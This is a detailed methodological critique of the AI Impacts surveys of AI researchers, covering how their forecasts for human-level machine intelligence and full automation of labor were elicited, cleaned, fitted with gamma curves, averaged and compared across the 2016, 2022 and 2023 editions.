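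Registering the 2023 survey and its analysis plan in advance (preregistration) protected against researchers trying several analyses and publishing the one they liked best. That risk was already limited for the HLMI date, because the 2016 paper had set out how to combine the answers and readers would have noticed a new method. Preregistration matters more for the new questions, which had no precedent. It does not protect against ambiguous or otherwise badly worded questions.

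### Keeping the old wording or improving it

The difference between the two framings is the best reason to keep the wording the same from one survey to the next. If logically equivalent questions produce different dates, a new definition of HLMI could easily shift the forecast by several years. If the team had rewritten the question in 2023, nobody could tell how much of the forecast's move from 2060 to 2047 reflected a change in researchers' expectations. AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to Zhang's 2019 follow-up.

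But the old wording has become dated. In October 2023, respondents could still read that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples to learn to classify images, a claim that cited a 2015 paper. They were also still estimating when AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay, almost a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The team kept every 2016 task, including any it thought AI had already achieved. Respondents who believe that machines can already do a task must, awkwardly, answer "zero" when asked how many years it will take.

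Some questions may have been confusing from the start. In the block on inputs to progress, more people than Grace and colleagues expected answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress, and they suspect that some of these respondents misunderstood the question. Repeating such a question makes the results comparable across editions, but those results may partly reflect the misunderstanding.

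Identically worded questions are also not fully comparable across editions. "In 40 years" meant 2056 in the 2016 survey and 2063 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 team also changed the order and flow of the questions, and if the occupation questions do push the FAOL date later, what comes before a question can matter as much as its wording.

For two questions in 2023, the team randomly gave some people the old version and others a new one. This kept the answers comparable with earlier editions and measured the effect of the new wording. The question about safety research had always included four examples, and half of those who got it in 2023 saw a fifth, about reducing bias in AI models. The extra example made no significant difference, so the team combined the answers. For the extinction question, some people saw the version with the 100-year limit and others saw the version without it.

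The team could have done the same with the mistaken 40 years. In 2023, 837 people answered the HLMI question with fixed years. If the team had given 200 of them a 50-year version, more than 600 would still have answered the old one. That is more than the 461 people who answered the HLMI question in either framing in 2022.

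## Turning individual answers into one forecast

The 2047 date comes from a calculation that the 2016 team devised and both later editions kept. Grace and colleagues discarded answers that made no sense, fitted a smooth curve to each remaining set of three numbers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Most of the choices in this calculation barely affect the HLMI date, but two of them, how to combine the framings and whether to keep HLMI separate from FAOL, can move it by seven years or more.

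### Cleaning the answers

Respondents typed their forecasts into blank boxes, and some entries were unusable. The table shows how many answers the team removed from the timing questions, where an "answer" is a set of three numbers about one milestone.

| Reason for removal | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fell over time | 92 | 555 |
| Probabilities added up to 100, and the same person gave falling ones elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
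| No number for the probability | 6 | 21 |
| No number for the year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| All answers before cleaning | 5,218 | 17,793 |

If no answer falls under two headings, the team discarded 4.2% of the answers in 2022 and 7.6% in 2023.

People who gave falling probabilities had probably taken the three periods as separate slots and divided 100% among them. This mistake is visible in an answer of 50, 30 and 20, but an answer of 20, 30 and 50 could be either the same mistake or a valid forecast. The team removed such an answer only if the person had given falling probabilities in answer to another question.

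That rule keeps valid answers that happen to add up to 100, but it also keeps some from people who misread the question. Suppose someone means a 20% chance in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% after that. They are giving a 50% chance to the first 20 years, but the analysts record 30%. Any such answers still in the data make the forecast too late. They can arise only in the fixed-years framing, so they may explain a little of the gap between the two framings. Grace and colleagues don't estimate how many there are, and their appendix gives two sets of counts for 2023. In one, 206 people gave falling probabilities and 67 lost answers under the rule about sums, while in the other the numbers are 196 and 7.

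Some people in the fixed-probabilities group typed a calendar year, such as 2033, into a box meant for a number of years, which would have put the milestone two thousand years away. The team treated any number between 2000 and 3000 as a date and subtracted the year of the survey. This changed the answer of anyone who meant 2,500 years to 477, but that makes little difference to the date of a 50% chance.

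Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity". In 2022 the analysts replaced these words with the largest number that any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they replaced them with 100,000,000 years.

### Fitting a curve to three numbers

The analysts can't average the raw answers of the two groups, because one group gave probabilities and the other gave years. They can average whole curves, so they turn each person's three numbers into one. They use the gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the milestone has arrived within t years is

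F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles every date. The shape governs how the chance of arrival changes as the wait goes on. With k = 1, a milestone that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving in every year. With k above 1, that chance starts near zero and climbs.

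For each answer, a program searches for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

Here p₁ is the probability for year t₁, and so on. This is a least-squares fit, with errors measured in probability. It often works well. For example, Adamczewski found median answers for HLMI in the 2023 fixed-probabilities group of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 reaches those probabilities at 5, 20 and 53 years.

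The gamma shape can't represent the belief that HLMI will arrive either within ten years or not for a century, because its probability is concentrated around a single period. Its cumulative probability also always reaches 100% eventually, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) points out that respondents may believe HLMI will never arrive.

Suppose someone answers 20 years for a 10% chance, 60 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%. The best-fitting curve follows the first two answers and then rises to 100%. At 100 million years, the stand-in for "never", it misses the 90% answer by ten percentage points, which adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares. A stand-in of ten thousand years would add the same amount. This is probably one reason Grace and colleagues found their results "insensitive" to the number they chose. Because the curve rises to 100%, the forecast also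 leaves out this person's doubt about whether HLMI will ever come.

With only two adjustable numbers, the gamma curve usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points. Adamczewski ranked the fits by quality and found the typical one acceptable, but in roughly the worst 15% the curve matched two points and was well off the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. That miss adds little to the squared error, even though it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Adamczewski would replace squared error with log loss, which penalises unwarranted near-certainty much more heavily, and notes that the earlier papers never justified choosing the gamma curve.

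None of this matters much for HLMI, and you can roughly check the forecast without gamma curves. In the 2023 fixed-years group, the mean probability of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 35 years, and the fitted curves cross it at 34.

The FAOL date depends more on the fitted curve. The fixed-years question about FAOL stopped at 50 years, or 2073, and the mean probability by then was only 25%. The published date of 2116 is 43 years later, so for the half of respondents who got this question, there are only extrapolated curves at that date. For some of them, even the curve is arbitrary. At least 15% of that group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, and any curve that stays near 0% until 2073 almost perfectly fits a person who entered 0% for all three periods. Whether the curve then rises in 2150 or in the year 20,000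 depends on where the fitting program stops.

### Averaging the curves

The aggregate forecast is the plain average of the individual curves. For n respondents,

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which A(t) reaches 0.5. Statisticians call this average a mixture. It is the forecast of someone who picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's beliefs.

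Two imaginary respondents show how it behaves. Give both of them gamma curves with k = 1, which simplify to F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the person's own 50% point. Ana's is 10 years and Ben's is 100. The average of their curves reaches 50% when

2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1

which happens at about 26 years.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
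| Ben | 15 | 100 | 332 |
| Average of the two curves | 3 | 26 | 232 |
| Average after adding Cleo, who says "never" | 4.5 | 100 | Not reached |

Averaging their two dates would have given 55 years. The curves give an earlier answer because probability cannot go above 100%. By year 26, Ana's probability is 84% and Ben's is 16%, which average to 50%. If Ben's date were 1,000 years off instead of 100, the average of the curves would reach 50% after about 49 years, but the average of the two dates would rise from 55 years to 505.

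The early part of the average comes almost entirely from Ana's forecast and the late part from Ben's. The same thing happened in the 2023 survey, where a minority with very short forecasts made the average reach 10% earlier. The averaged curve reached 10% after four years, in 2027, but the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put the 10% point at five years, and the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave HLMI only a 10% chance within ten years.

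Cleo's curve stays at zero for any period that matters. Including it moves the average's 50% point from 26 years to about 100, and the average can never rise above two-thirds. The exact number the analysts record for her "never" matters less, as long as it is large. If they set her 50% point at 1,000 years, the average would reach 50% after 85 years, and at 10,000 years, after 98. The 2022 rule could therefore have brought the date forward only if the largest number anyone else gave was fairly small.

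Discarding Cleo would change the result far more, bringing the date back to 26 years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, did discard such answers. It treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the calculations. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer. The resulting forecasts therefore reflect only respondents who thought the event would happen at some point.

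Averaging dates works badly in real surveys too. Müller and Bostrom reported a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI, but a mean of 2081. In the 2018 conference survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of a single AI system that could do 99% of human tasks was 50 years, and the mean was 106. The gap is much larger in the 2023 data, where the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. One "never" among roughly 220 answers, entered as 100 million years, is enough to produce a mean of that size.

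### One question, two dates

Every average so far mixes the two framings. Separately, they give very different dates for HLMI in 2023.

| Framing | People | Years to a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 875 | 17 | 2040 |
| Fixed years | 837 | 34 | 2057 |
| Combined | 1,712 | 24 | 2047 |

Given the random assignment, the seventeen-year gap almost certainly comes from the form of the question. It is larger than the thirteen-year shift in the headline date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

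In a regression on the 2016 data, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities framing shortened a respondent's forecast by roughly 30%. Zhang and colleagues reported that it shortened forecasts by 57% in their 2019 follow-up, but they seem to have misread their coefficient, which is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale. This means the fixed-probabilities forecasts were 57% as long as the others, or 43% shorter. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities forecasts were 50% shorter.

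The two groups' answers can overlap very little, as they did for the job of retail salesperson. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. Adamczewski found that about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% chance earlier than 2043.

Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so the choice to average them can't be treated as a correction. The best reading of the 2023 survey is 2040 if people answer accurately when they give years, and 2057 if they answer accurately when they give probabilities. The published 2047 would be right if the truth lay in between, but nothing in the data shows that it does. The combined date also depends on the even split of respondents between the two framings. If the team had asked three-quarters of them to give years for fixed probabilities and pooled everyone in the same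 way, the same opinions would have produced a date closer to 2040.

The argument for averaging across framings is that using only one would produce a larger error if it were the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues call for research into why the framing effect occurs and which framing produces more accurate forecasts.

Another option is to publish two results. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did this in a survey that asked AI researchers when an AI system might have experiences of its own. The median researcher in one group gave a 25% chance by 2034, and the median researcher in the other gave 2050 as the year when the chance would reach 50%. Readers get no single date, but they can see what each group was asked and what it answered. For HLMI in 2023, the equivalent would be to print "2040 or 2057, depending on the question" wherever 2047 now appears alone.

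### What the confidence band covers

The published graphs show a shaded band around the averaged curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The analysts produce it by bootstrapping, which means resampling their own data. For the 2023 HLMI curve, they would draw 1,714 respondents at random from the 1,714 they have, allowing repeats, and average their curves. They repeat this many times (10,000 in 2016) and shade the middle 95% of these averages at each year. They always draw a person's whole curve rather than single points, because one person's three numbers are not independent evidence.

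The band estimates how much the average would move if the survey had happened to draw different respondents from the same population. It narrows as the sample grows. With 1,714 respondents instead of 461, the 2023 band should be about half as wide as the 2022 band even if opinion was equally divided both times. In the caption to their graph, Grace and colleagues warn that the thinner band comes from the larger sample, not from "respondents' predictions converging".

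If a thousand respondents were drawn from a field in which half the researchers think like Ana and half like Ben, their average at year 26 would be close to 50%, with a band from about 48% to 52%. No respondent would give a probability near that range, since about half would say 84% and the rest 16%.

The real respondents are more evenly spread, but they disagree about as much. When the 2023 fixed-years group was asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. In the other group, the middle 70% of answers put the 50% point between 7 and 50 years away. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph, and recommends shading the middle half of the curves instead of the bootstrap band. That would be an improvement, because a casual reader is likely to take any shaded band for the range of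 expert opinion. The survey's own graphs show the spread only through a few randomly chosen individual curves.

The band also excludes errors that a larger sample would not reduce, such as those caused by nonresponse, the choice of gamma curves, or the mix of framings.

### Other curves and other averages

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 survey, recalculated the forecast from the 2016 answers. They kept the gamma fits but took the median of everyone's k and the median of everyone's θ, then drew one curve from those two values. This moved the date for a 50% chance of HLMI from 2061 to 2058.

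They preferred this method because studies of forecasting had found it more accurate, and because a few extreme respondents have less influence on it. It departs from the analysis plan they had registered for their 2019 survey, so they also ran the planned method on the new data and got nearly the same 50% year. The method's weakness is that it treats k and θ as unrelated, so its curve may combine a typical shape with a typical scale that no single respondent gave together. The curve is also steeper than the mixture, which makes the forecast look more certain. For Ana and Ben, the method would give 55 years, because the median of two numbers is their midpoint. With hundreds of respondents spread between the extremes, the difference mostly disappears.

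Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data is much more thorough. It tests the effects of changing the curve, the measure of fit, the average and the definition of the event being forecast.

Replacing the gamma curves with other standard families, or with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, hardly changes the aggregate. Neither does using log loss instead of squared error. The gamma curves fit a minority of answers badly, but those errors seem largely to cancel out. The result doesn't depend on Adamczewski's flexible curves, which are proprietary, though the fitted versions are public.

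The choice of average matters more at the ends of the curve than in the middle. Adamczewski takes the median of the respondents' probabilities at each year instead of the mean. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the median is always Ben's probability. The 50% point is 100 years, the same as with the mean, but the 10% point moves from 4.5 years to 15, and the curve reaches 90% after 332 years, whereas the mean never does. In the real data, the median also gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or years.

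A more radical alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging probabilities, which gives extreme answers more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average is still about 5%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the person who says 0.1% has a good reason for it or is merely overconfident. The method breaks down on these data anyway, because so many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could apply it only by capping the extreme answers, and the level of the cap then determined the result.

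The last change is to the event being forecast, and it moves the headline date by decades. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, giving each wording equal weight.

| Method (2023 data) | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

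The date for a 50% chance moves from 2047 to 2073. Almost all of that shift comes from the pooling, since the new curves and the median barely change the middle of the HLMI forecast. The 80% date is 2103, earlier than in either of the original forecasts, because the median changes the late part of the curve. Adamczewski's run of the original method reproduces the HLMI date exactly but puts FAOL at 2110, six years before the published 2116. Adamczewski does not explain the difference, but the FAOL date, unlike the HLMI date, rests on extrapolation, so small changes in the fitting could easily shift it.

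The argument for pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers is consistency. Grace and colleagues already average two framings that give dates seventeen years apart, because they treat them as the same question, and they accept that HLMI and FAOL look like nearly the same event. The argument against pooling is that the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in their assumptions and in what comes before them. Fixed years and fixed probabilities are two ways of reporting one belief, but respondents may well have pictured different events when they read about "tasks" and "occupations". Adamczewski reports only moderate confidence in the pooling. The pooled date is best treated as a measure of how much the wording matters, and 2047 as the answer to the HLMI question alone.

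Adamczewski had to write new software for this analysis. The earlier analysis used notebooks whose cells someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. The new code is public, and AI Impacts plans to use it for future editions.

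## Reading the forecasts for human-level AI in each edition

The table gives the years in which the averaged curves reached 10% and 50%, as Grace and colleagues report in the 2025 paper. The numbers in brackets are years after the survey.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 (9) | 2029 (7) | 2027 (4) |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 (45) | 2060 (38) | 2047 (24) |
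| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 (20) | 2050 (28) | 2037 (14) |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 (122) | 2164 (142) | 2116 (93) |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Unlike the other counts, the 2016 counts include answers that the team later threw out as invalid, so the 2016 date for FAOL is based on answers from at most 97 people.

From 2016 to 2023, the 50% dates moved earlier, but the 10% dates moved slightly later. The later 10% dates are less surprising given that 2025 was nine years away for the 2016 respondents and barely two for the 2023 respondents. The year 2025 has passed without HLMI, but this hardly counts against the 2016 forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

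### Figures that differ between publications

The 2022 result has been published in several versions. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported 37 years, or 2059, and AI Impacts gave the unrounded figure of 36.6 years on its results page. The later papers give 2060. In a footnote to the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the code and better data cleaning, so the extra year does not reflect a change in respondents' opinions. The 2025 paper still gives 37 years in one place, although 2060 is 38 years after 2022.

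For FAOL in the 2016 survey, the 2025 paper gives the correct date, 2138, in its table of forecasts but 2136 in its text. The error probably comes from the 2017 paper, where Grace and colleagues wrote 122 years in the body and rounded it to 120 in the abstract. Counting 120 years from 2016 gives 2136.

AI Impacts also published 2016 figures of 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL. These are the median answers from people given the fixed-probabilities framing, calculated without fitting curves or averaging across framings, so they aren't comparable with the dates in the table. The 2017 paper's supplement gives 100 years instead of 90 for the same FAOL answer, and neither source explains the difference.

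### How far respondents disagree

The raw answers show the disagreement better than the averaged curves. This table gives the median answer to each question and the range containing the middle 70% of answers, based on figures Adamczewski compiled for the 2023 survey.

| Question | HLMI, median | HLMI, middle 70% | FAOL, median | FAOL, middle 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance | 5 | 2 to 20 | 40 | 10 to 100 |
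| Years to a 50% chance | 20 | 7 to 50 | 70 | 20 to 200 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 50 | 15 to 100 | 100 | 35 to 500 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% | 2% | 0% to 30% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 (FAOL) | 50% | 10% to 95% | 10% | 0% to 60% |

About 15% of the respondents who were asked the fixed-years question gave HLMI at least an even chance of arriving by 2033, and about as many gave it no chance of arriving by then. Both groups had published at the same few venues in the previous year, so they had access to much the same public research.

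Respondents disagreed more sharply about FAOL than about HLMI. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that individual FAOL curves give for 2080 and 2100, they fell into two clusters, one close to 0% and the other close to 100%. HLMI answers never split this way. The average FAOL curve crosses 50% in 2116 because the two groups roughly balance, and few respondents seem to have thought the chance by then was close to even.

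The published means allow a rough estimate of how many experts think human-level AI is impossible, because each "never" counts as 100 million years. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean was 1,310 years, too low for even one "never" among about 875 people. For a 90% chance, it was about 457,000 years, which implies four. The mean for a 50% chance of FAOL implies about three among nearly 390 people. The view that human-level AI is impossible was therefore rare, at least among people who could answer "never". People in the fixed-years framing could only give a 0% chance within 40 or 50 years.

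Respondents may not realise how much their forecasts differ. In 2016 more than half of the respondents who were asked guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, which AI Impacts took as a sign that they were unaware of the spread. By 2023 the share had fallen to 44%, with 46% saying "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". But the question is a poor test of awareness, because someone whose forecast is near the median is right to say that they agree with the typical researcher, even if they know that opinions vary enormously.

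### Respondents from Asia and North America

The 2017 paper has a section headed "Asians expect HLMI 44 years before North Americans" (30 years versus 74), and its abstract also mentions the difference. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). These figures use place of undergraduate study as a proxy for country of origin. Many in the Asian group had since moved elsewhere to study or work, so the figures don't compare laboratories in Asia with laboratories in America.

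Grace and colleagues ran a regression to check whether gender, citations, seniority or question framing explained the gap. With those held equal, North Americans predicted a wait for human-level AI about 2.9 times as long as Asians did, and Europeans predicted one about 1.7 times as long.

A general habit of giving shorter times would be a simple explanation, but the answers about jobs don't fit it well.

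| Years to a 50% chance (2016 survey) | Asia | North America | How much shorter in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 4% |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 50% |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 23% |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 12% |
| HLMI | 30 | 74 | 59% |
| FAOL | 104.2 | 168.6 | 38% |

The two groups nearly agreed about truck drivers and were fairly close on AI researchers. Europeans expected machines to take over AI research in 80 years, sooner than either group did. These comparisons are shaky because fewer than a hundred people answered the occupation questions in 2016. If the regional mix was the same as in the whole survey, each region's figures outside the HLMI row are based on about 25 to 30 people.

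In all three editions, respondents from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those from North America. The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 aren't directly comparable, because the 2016 figure compares Asia with North America alone, while the 2023 figure compares it with all other regions combined, including Europe, whose respondents were closer to the Asian view in 2016. The 2023 comparison is also much more reliable because it includes 624 respondents from Asia and 985 from other regions.

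None of the papers explains the regional difference. It might reflect different expectations about technology, different readings of "every task", or which students go on to publish at these conferences, but the survey data doesn't show which.

### Why HLMI and FAOL should arrive together

HLMI covers every task that a nurse, a plumber or a judge does at work, so FAOL can't come after it. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should give FAOL at least a 50% chance by then.

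HLMI covers every task, so its forecast is consistent with the later one for full automation of labor only if an occupation is more than its tasks. But the other things a nurse has to do, such as deciding what to do next, noticing when something is wrong and keeping track of a dozen patients at once, look like tasks too.

Respondents nevertheless put the 50% date for FAOL 77 years after the one for HLMI in 2016, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023. In 2016 this gap was wider than the gap between Asian and North American respondents. Asian respondents put FAOL 104 years away, later than the 74 years that North Americans gave for HLMI.

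The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in the raw 2023 answers, so the fitted curves did not create it. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The dates for a 10% chance were only 10 years apart that year, but FAOL was still 3.5 times as far away as HLMI, close to the 3.9 times for a 50% chance. Respondents seem to have put FAOL later by a similar proportion across the whole forecast.

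The survey data bear on each of the explanations that Grace and colleagues have suggested, and some of them come out looking weak.

The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and the FAOL question did not. In 2023 the mean chance within ten years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If respondents thought of the two as the same event, this assumption could explain the whole gap only if they saw a roughly two-in-three chance of a catastrophe blocking it in a decade when it would otherwise have arrived. Few AI researchers can have been that pessimistic, so the assumption probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

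Respondents' answers about particular jobs suggest that they did not see physical work as the hardest to automate. This counts against the explanation that FAOL looks harder because people picture physical work only when asked about occupations, and robots lag behind software. In 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027 and do retail work by 2031, and of the four occupations they put AI researcher last, although it needs the least physical skill. The jobs that the 2023 respondents named as likely to be among the last to become automatable were also mostly desk jobs. Computing and mathematics came up most often, followed by the sciences (77 answers), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Of these, only healthcare involves much manual work.

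Some respondents may have ignored the instruction to disregard adoption when they dated full automation of labor (FAOL), since the phrase sounds like a description of an economy with no human workers left. The same mistake seems unlikely in the separate job forecasts. Replacing every truck driver within eleven years of 2016 would have been a very fast rollout, so respondents who gave such dates were presumably thinking of feasibility. They could still have misread the final question, on FAOL, and no one asked them how they had understood it.

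Respondents answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) just after estimating when the job they expected to hold out longest would be automated. There is good evidence that this earlier estimate determined their date for FAOL. In the 2016 fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers for a 50% chance were 100 years for the last job and 90 years for FAOL. For a 90% chance, both were 200 years.

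The hold-out job can't fully explain the conflict with the HLMI forecasts, because the conflict had already appeared at an earlier question. The median 2016 respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years but only a 1% chance that machines could replace AI researchers by then. In 2023 the averaged forecasts for both surgeons and AI researchers fell after 2050, later than the forecast for HLMI, even though HLMI includes everything they do. If the order of the questions matters, thinking about a concrete job may be enough to make respondents forecast later dates.

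Respondents may think of a "task" as something short and self-contained, such as translating a page, and an "occupation" as years of varied work. AI Impacts pointed out in 2017 that a milestone like "math research" should come before the job of "math researcher", which includes much else. The 2023 answers show the same pattern. Respondents gave a 50% chance that within 19 years AI could carry out a machine learning study and write the paper, but they expected it to take longer before AI could do the job of an AI researcher.

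This still doesn't explain why HLMI also came out earlier than one of the tasks. In the preprint, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics reaches a 50% chance after 27 years, three years later than HLMI. The difference is small, and different people answered the two questions. A respondent could also argue that a machine can be better than human workers at mathematics without solving a problem no human has solved. Still, the HLMI date is early compared with the same community's forecasts for several things HLMI would have to include.

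The most likely account combines the last two explanations. People form a general impression of how fast AI is improving when asked about "every task", but think of specific obstacles when asked about particular jobs. If so, the FAOL date fits the detailed answers better than the HLMI date does, which makes it the more considered forecast. It isn't necessarily more accurate, because people who dwell on obstacles can also underestimate how soon AI will overcome them.

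When announcing the 2022 result, Grace described the HLMI figure as biased by the omission of FAOL. In the same EA Forum discussion, a reader worried that people would pick whichever date suited their argument, and advised quoting both questions and giving ranges instead of single years. This is sound advice, because neither 2047 nor 2116 alone represents what the respondents as a group believed.

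### Extrapolating from progress in each area

AI Impacts also tried to estimate when human-level AI would arrive without asking respondents for a date. It extrapolated from how far they thought their own areas had come since they started working in them. The method comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who found that it implied much later dates than asking people directly.

In 2023, the median projection reached human level in 19 years, or 2042, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues call the method "very rough", and one difficulty is the arithmetic. They describe dividing the time a respondent has worked in an area by the fraction of the way to human level covered in that time. For someone who has spent five years in an area and thinks it has come 26% of the way, this gives 19 years from when that person started, so only 14 remain. Either the paper leaves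 out a subtraction that the team made, or the published median is several years too long.

The projection also assumes a steady pace. Among the 2023 respondents, 60% said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Grace and colleagues conclude that the projected times should tend to be too long. That holds if the acceleration continues, but the last part of the work could be the hardest, as it has been for self-driving cars. Most respondents were also extrapolating from a short record, since their median time in the area was five years.

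The larger difficulty is drawing conclusions about AI as a whole from forecasts for single areas. HLMI requires machines to be better than people at everything, so the slowest area matters more than the median one. Yet some areas may not matter at all. Reinforcement learning, for example, is a method rather than a task like speech recognition, and machines might reach HLMI by other methods while reinforcement learning stayed far behind. Researchers also don't study every task that people do for a living. And the question was only about "roughly human level abilities", a lower bar than HLMI, which requires machines to be better and cheaper than people.

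Grace and colleagues argue that it would still be surprising if most researchers expected their own areas to reach human level much earlier or later than AI in general. The 19-year figure is compatible with both the HLMI date and the FAOL date, even though this argument makes it seem to favor the HLMI date. Half of the areas could reach human level by 2042 while the slowest take until the next century, and the slowest areas would determine when the last job could be automated.

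## Comparing editions: why the 2023 forecast came 13 years earlier

A researcher who expected HLMI in 2061 and never changed her mind would have answered "45 years" in 2016 and "39 years" in 2022. The combined forecast fell from 45 years to 38, so the predicted date moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060.

In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for FAOL moved from 2164 to 2116. Counting from 2023, HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, and FAOL from 141 years away to 93. Both waits shortened by about a third, although the FAOL date moved by almost four times as many years.

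The 48-year drop in the FAOL date is harder to trust than the HLMI drop because the earlier FAOL forecasts were less consistent. The FAOL date had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, so the 2023 date was only 22 years earlier than the 2016 one. The date for a 10% chance of FAOL went from 2036 to 2050 and then back to 2037. Part of the 48-year drop may therefore have occurred because the 202 people who dated FAOL in 2022 happened to give unusually late answers. By contrast, the HLMI dates from 2016 and 2022 were within a year of each other.

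### Whether chance could explain it

Two random samples of researchers will give somewhat different averages even if nobody's views have changed. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether the shift was larger than this sampling variation. They compared how many years the 2022 and 2023 respondents gave for a 50% chance in the fixed-probabilities framing.

Yuen's test compares trimmed means, which prevent one extreme answer from dominating the result. The analyst sorts each group's answers, drops a fixed share from each end (often a fifth) and averages the rest. If ten people answer 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 50 years, and "never", dropping the two lowest and two highest answers leaves six, with a mean of 18.7 years. The ordinary mean, with "never" entered as 100 million years, would be about ten million years.

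The test then divides the difference between the trimmed means by its standard error:

T = (M₂₀₂₂ − M₂₀₂₃) / √(d₂₀₂₂ + d₂₀₂₃)

Here M is a group's trimmed mean and d is that mean's squared standard error. Each group has its own d, so the groups can differ in size and spread. For HLMI the difference was 12.5 years and T was 4.96, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 years. The team used the bootstrap version, resampling the data many times to see how large T tends to get by chance.

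The table shows how much shorter the trimmed mean wait was in 2023 than in 2022.

| Milestone | Shortening in years | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 | 0.0001 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | 0.005 |
| Job the respondent named as among the last | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | 0.026 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | 0.007 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | 0.041 |
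| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | 0.006 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | 0.908 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two populations would have answered alike. For HLMI it is about one in ten thousand, so chance in sampling is a very poor explanation for the difference.

The test compares the number of years from each survey to the forecast date, so about one year of each difference is the time that passed between the surveys. Subtracting that year from the HLMI interval leaves roughly 7 to 16 years, still far from zero. The FAOL interval also stays above zero, but it is so wide that the true shift could be 12 years or 61.

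Grace and colleagues ran the test on 39 milestones, including the 32 repeated tasks. Thirteen had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about two. Under a strict correction for multiple tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.001, only the change in HLMI remains significant. The evidence that researchers changed their forecast is therefore much stronger for HLMI than for FAOL or any particular job.

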